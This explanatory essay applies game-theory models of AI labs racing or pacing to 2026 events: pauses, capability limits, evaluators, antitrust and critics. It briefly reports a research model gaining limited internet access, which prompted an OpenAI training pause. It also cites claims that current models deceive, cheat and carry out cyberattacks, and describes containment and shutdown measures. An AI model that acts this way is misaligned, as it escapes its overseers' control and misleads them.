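Leading developers have asked Congress for rules that would bind all of them. Until Congress passes some, they can slow down only by choice. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather slow down might still fail to. (The worked examples again use invented numbers.)

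### When each firm would choose to hold back

Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled *pacing*, or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than racing. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Firms that pace together stay exactly on the threshold and run no risk.

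Development costs nothing in the model. Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

profit = e^(αA − βB)

so its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Suppose racing adds 40 percentage points to a firm's yearly profit growth and takes 30 points off its rival's, and the threshold rises at half of racing speed. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 5 points to each firm's growth, and neither will stick to pacing if the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold is less than 5 percent.

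Now suppose a firm is sure that its rival will race. It would give up half of the 40 points that its own racing adds by pacing, so it will race too unless the risk is above 20 percent. When the risk is between 5 and 20 percent, each firm will do what it expects the other to do.

| | Only racing lasts | Either can last | Only pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule for the yearly risk | below (1−g)(α−β) | in between | above (1−g)α |
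| Threshold rises at 50% of racing speed | below 5% | 5–20% | above 20% |
| Threshold rises at 80% of racing speed | below 2% | 2–8% | above 8% |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the yearly risk is 10 percent, speeding up safety progress from 50 to 80 percent of racing speed would rule out the race. Patience also helps if the danger grows as firms get further above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily, racing can remain possible even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

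In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin says that AI firms see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance about the others. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, which is the low-risk case in the table, assurance would not help, because each firm would do better to race even if its rival held back. Hassabis's answer fits the middle case, where a firm that trusted its rivals to slow down would want to slow down too. But such a statement is easy to make in public, and the model assumes that both firms agree on the risk. If one firm puts the yearly risk at 3 percent and the other at 15 percent, the first will probably race and the second will have to decide whether to follow.

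A leader also gives up more by pacing than its rival does. In the model, the firm that is ahead slows or stops until the other catches up, and then they pace together. The leader loses its head start, which was the source of its profit in the all-pay auction. If it slows down and its rival never does, it loses the lead and gets nothing in return. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this mistake costs the leader about 1.5 percent of the value of its future profits, which is enough to keep it racing. And if safety research is already far behind, the leader never stops, because it would have to wait too long with models that remain dangerous.

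### Models that rivals can't see

Firms in the middle case can deter each other from racing by threatening to race if they catch the other doing so. The threat is weaker when firms keep their best models secret, because a firm can then race for months before anyone notices, and it keeps the lead it has built when its rival responds.

In the same example, suppose firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 40 months between building a model and revealing it when the yearly risk is 10 percent, but only about 8 months when the risk is 6 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer could shorten the delay, and a firm might gain by inviting them in, because its rival would then have less reason to fear that the firm is racing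 in secret.

### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can't start again once they stop. The danger comes only from developing new capabilities, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately what the other does, the race ends at a definite point. Eventually the danger is so great that a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped and was no longer a threat. From then on, either firm can safely stop first, because it knows the other will follow at once.

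If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped racing, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, both firms may race until disaster, but the delay may need to be very long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with its rates read as yearly, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Even then, racing until disaster becomes possible only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

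The outcome is much worse if each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy" type that would never stop. The firms can still agree to stop on the same day, but each will be tempted to carry on until it sees proof that the other has stopped. Carrying on is a bad idea when proof takes years to arrive, because the firm runs an enormous risk in the meantime. But if proof arrives within months, the added risk is small, so each firm waits for the other to stop and neither does.

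Suppose each firm in the same example sees an 8 percent chance that its rival is sane. An agreed stopping date can work if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, but it fails if news takes between 7 and 28 months. If news takes less than 7 months, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a sane rival will soon follow.

However, detection has this perverse effect only when trust is very low. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that it occurs in this example when each firm sees roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance that the other would ever stop. The effect also depends on firms stopping permanently. In their later model, where firms can pause and resume, faster detection only helps. Real pauses are more like those in the later model, so the perverse effect is a weak argument against inspecting AI firms.

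A variation on the same model is more worrying. Suppose the danger from existing AI remains after everybody stops. A firm then stops only if another year of progress would add less to its profit growth than

yearly increase in the risk / (discount rate + current risk)

With a discount rate of 10 percent and a risk that rises by 5 points a year, a firm facing a current risk of 10 percent would continue only if it gained more than 25 percent growth. At a current risk of 40 percent, it would continue for anything above 10 percent. A firm that gains 20 percent would therefore stop at the lower risk but continue at the higher one, because it has less left to lose, like the banks that gambled once their future profits had shrunk.

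### Who slowed down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI that helps to build its successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but Fortune (2026) reported that a pause would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop on the same terms. By September, Amodei (2026) was asking for something less drastic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that firms in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did.

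Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Seventeen days later he signed the White House Accord, which doesn't limit the pace of AI development.

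OpenAI has twice paused some of its training. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

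Anthropic has delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No security incident forced the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

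None of these companies is known to have slowed down because a rival did. OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's call, and its second followed a problem with its own model. OpenAI hasn't announced a delay to match Anthropic's, though news of Anthropic's delay is only days old. So the pauses don't show the firms pacing each other as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic's delay is evidence against the view that no firm will give up time unless its rivals do, and judging by Gan's model, one firm's restraint can slow the others somewhat.

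Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This is a small sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. Both totals assume that each wait delays the next model by its full length, but researchers could probably do other useful work in the meantime.

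Rivals have been more willing to copy practices that take little time. Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls such imitation a "race to the top". To encourage it, he says, he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but thinks the drawbacks are too great, since Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI and pushes its rivals to do the same.

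### Limits on capability

On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of agreement. Laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A firm would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using *perplexity* as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the next word about as well as a guess among ten equally likely words.

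Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. Firms could therefore continue to race while obeying the limit.

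A better measure would make the proposal similar to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, with the agreed limit as the safety threshold. As in pacing, the leader would reach the limit first and have to wait there, while its rivals could keep racing until they caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic might both support such a plan now, when neither is far ahead, but a firm with a two-year lead would have much more to lose.

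### Checking on rivals

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would need a credible way for laboratories to show they had slowed down. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out in June that firms had no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, no agreed definition of "too fast" and no body with the authority to call a pause.

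The outside evaluators fill part of the first gap. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Rivals care most about how capable an unreleased model is and how soon its successor will arrive, and firms have good commercial reasons to keep both confidential. An evaluator could instead confirm only that a firm was below an agreed limit, which would reassure rivals without telling them how the firm reached its current level.

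### Developers outside the agreement

Suppose American developers agree to pace at half of racing speed, while developers elsewhere are six months behind and keep racing. The outsiders catch up in a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the agreement works as intended until then, because only the most capable firm creates danger. After that, the members face a rival that always races, and in the earlier example they would keep pacing only if the yearly risk was above 20 percent.

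If restrictions on chip exports cut the outsiders' speed by a quarter, they would need two years to catch up instead of one. Amodei's plan for China relies on roughly this effect. He would keep the export controls, seek cooperation on safety, and use the American lead to move more cautiously. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other's laboratories are moving.

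Such a plan also gives Chinese firms little reason to join. The controls are meant to keep them behind, and a firm that is behind gains by racing while the leaders wait. They might be more willing to join if they believed a disaster at an American laboratory would ruin them too.

### Competition law

Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of rivals that agree to produce less. Safety is a weak defence for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that the Act does not allow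 the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

The law is strict about such agreements because rivals allowed to jointly slow down a dangerous technology could also slow down a useful one. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial.

A developer can lawfully slow down by itself, and rivals can jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down without a contract, since each holds back because it sees the other doing so. But if executives privately promised each other to delay their models, a court could well find an unlawful agreement. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do might look like an invitation to collude. Congress could remove the doubt with a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements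 that a regulator has approved.

### Who would profit from a slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. The personal blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) similarly argues that the pause proposed in June is convenient for a company that would keep earning billions while its competitors stopped advancing. Amodei himself cites as a benefit that developers could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

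Contest theory gives the critics considerable support. In the raffle for a prize of 90, three firms each spend 20 and expect to keep 10. If they agreed to spend only 10 each, they would expect to keep 20, and if they spent nothing, they would expect to keep 30. But customers would wait longer for better agents.

A freeze would be especially valuable to a leader. In the all-pay auction for a prize of 100, a firm with a head start of 20 expects to keep 20. If an agreement stopped both firms from spending more, the leader would certainly win and keep all 100. Its rival would get nothing, which is also its expected gain from the race. Under a capability limit, the rival could catch up. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against a halt to new training than against a limit that every firm may reach.

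Share prices fit both views. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which is odd if investors expected a slowdown to protect profits. But firms that sell chips and data centres would lose from a slowdown even if developers gained. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the second essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the share price at least didn't fall in response to a six-week delay.

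### What firms would do with the time

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This contradicts the common worry that it is too late to slow down, but it is a forecast about research that nobody has done.

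OpenAI has made some visible changes since its second pause. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. These are real precautions, but we can't tell from them whether OpenAI gives more of its chips to safety research than before.

Delaying a training run frees chips more readily than cash, because Anthropic has already committed to most of its compute contracts and has to pay even if the run starts late. If pretraining would have used a fifth of its compute, a six-week delay would free about $0.9 billion worth at the rate it spent in the third quarter. That is four times what a safety team with 5 percent of the compute would use in that time. But Anthropic was paying a premium for extra capacity to serve its customers, so it would have a strong reason to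 sell them the spare compute. Its researchers could also use it for experiments that make the next model more capable when training resumes.

Whether firms use a delay for safety work may depend on how the delay ends. A fixed 14-day wait ends on schedule, whatever the firm has done. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, a firm could move on only when it had shown that its safeguards were adequate, so extra safety work would let it move on to its next model sooner. Firms would then have a reason to compete on safety work. If they could choose who judged the safeguards, they would also have a reason to look for the most lenient judge, as drivers in New York did.
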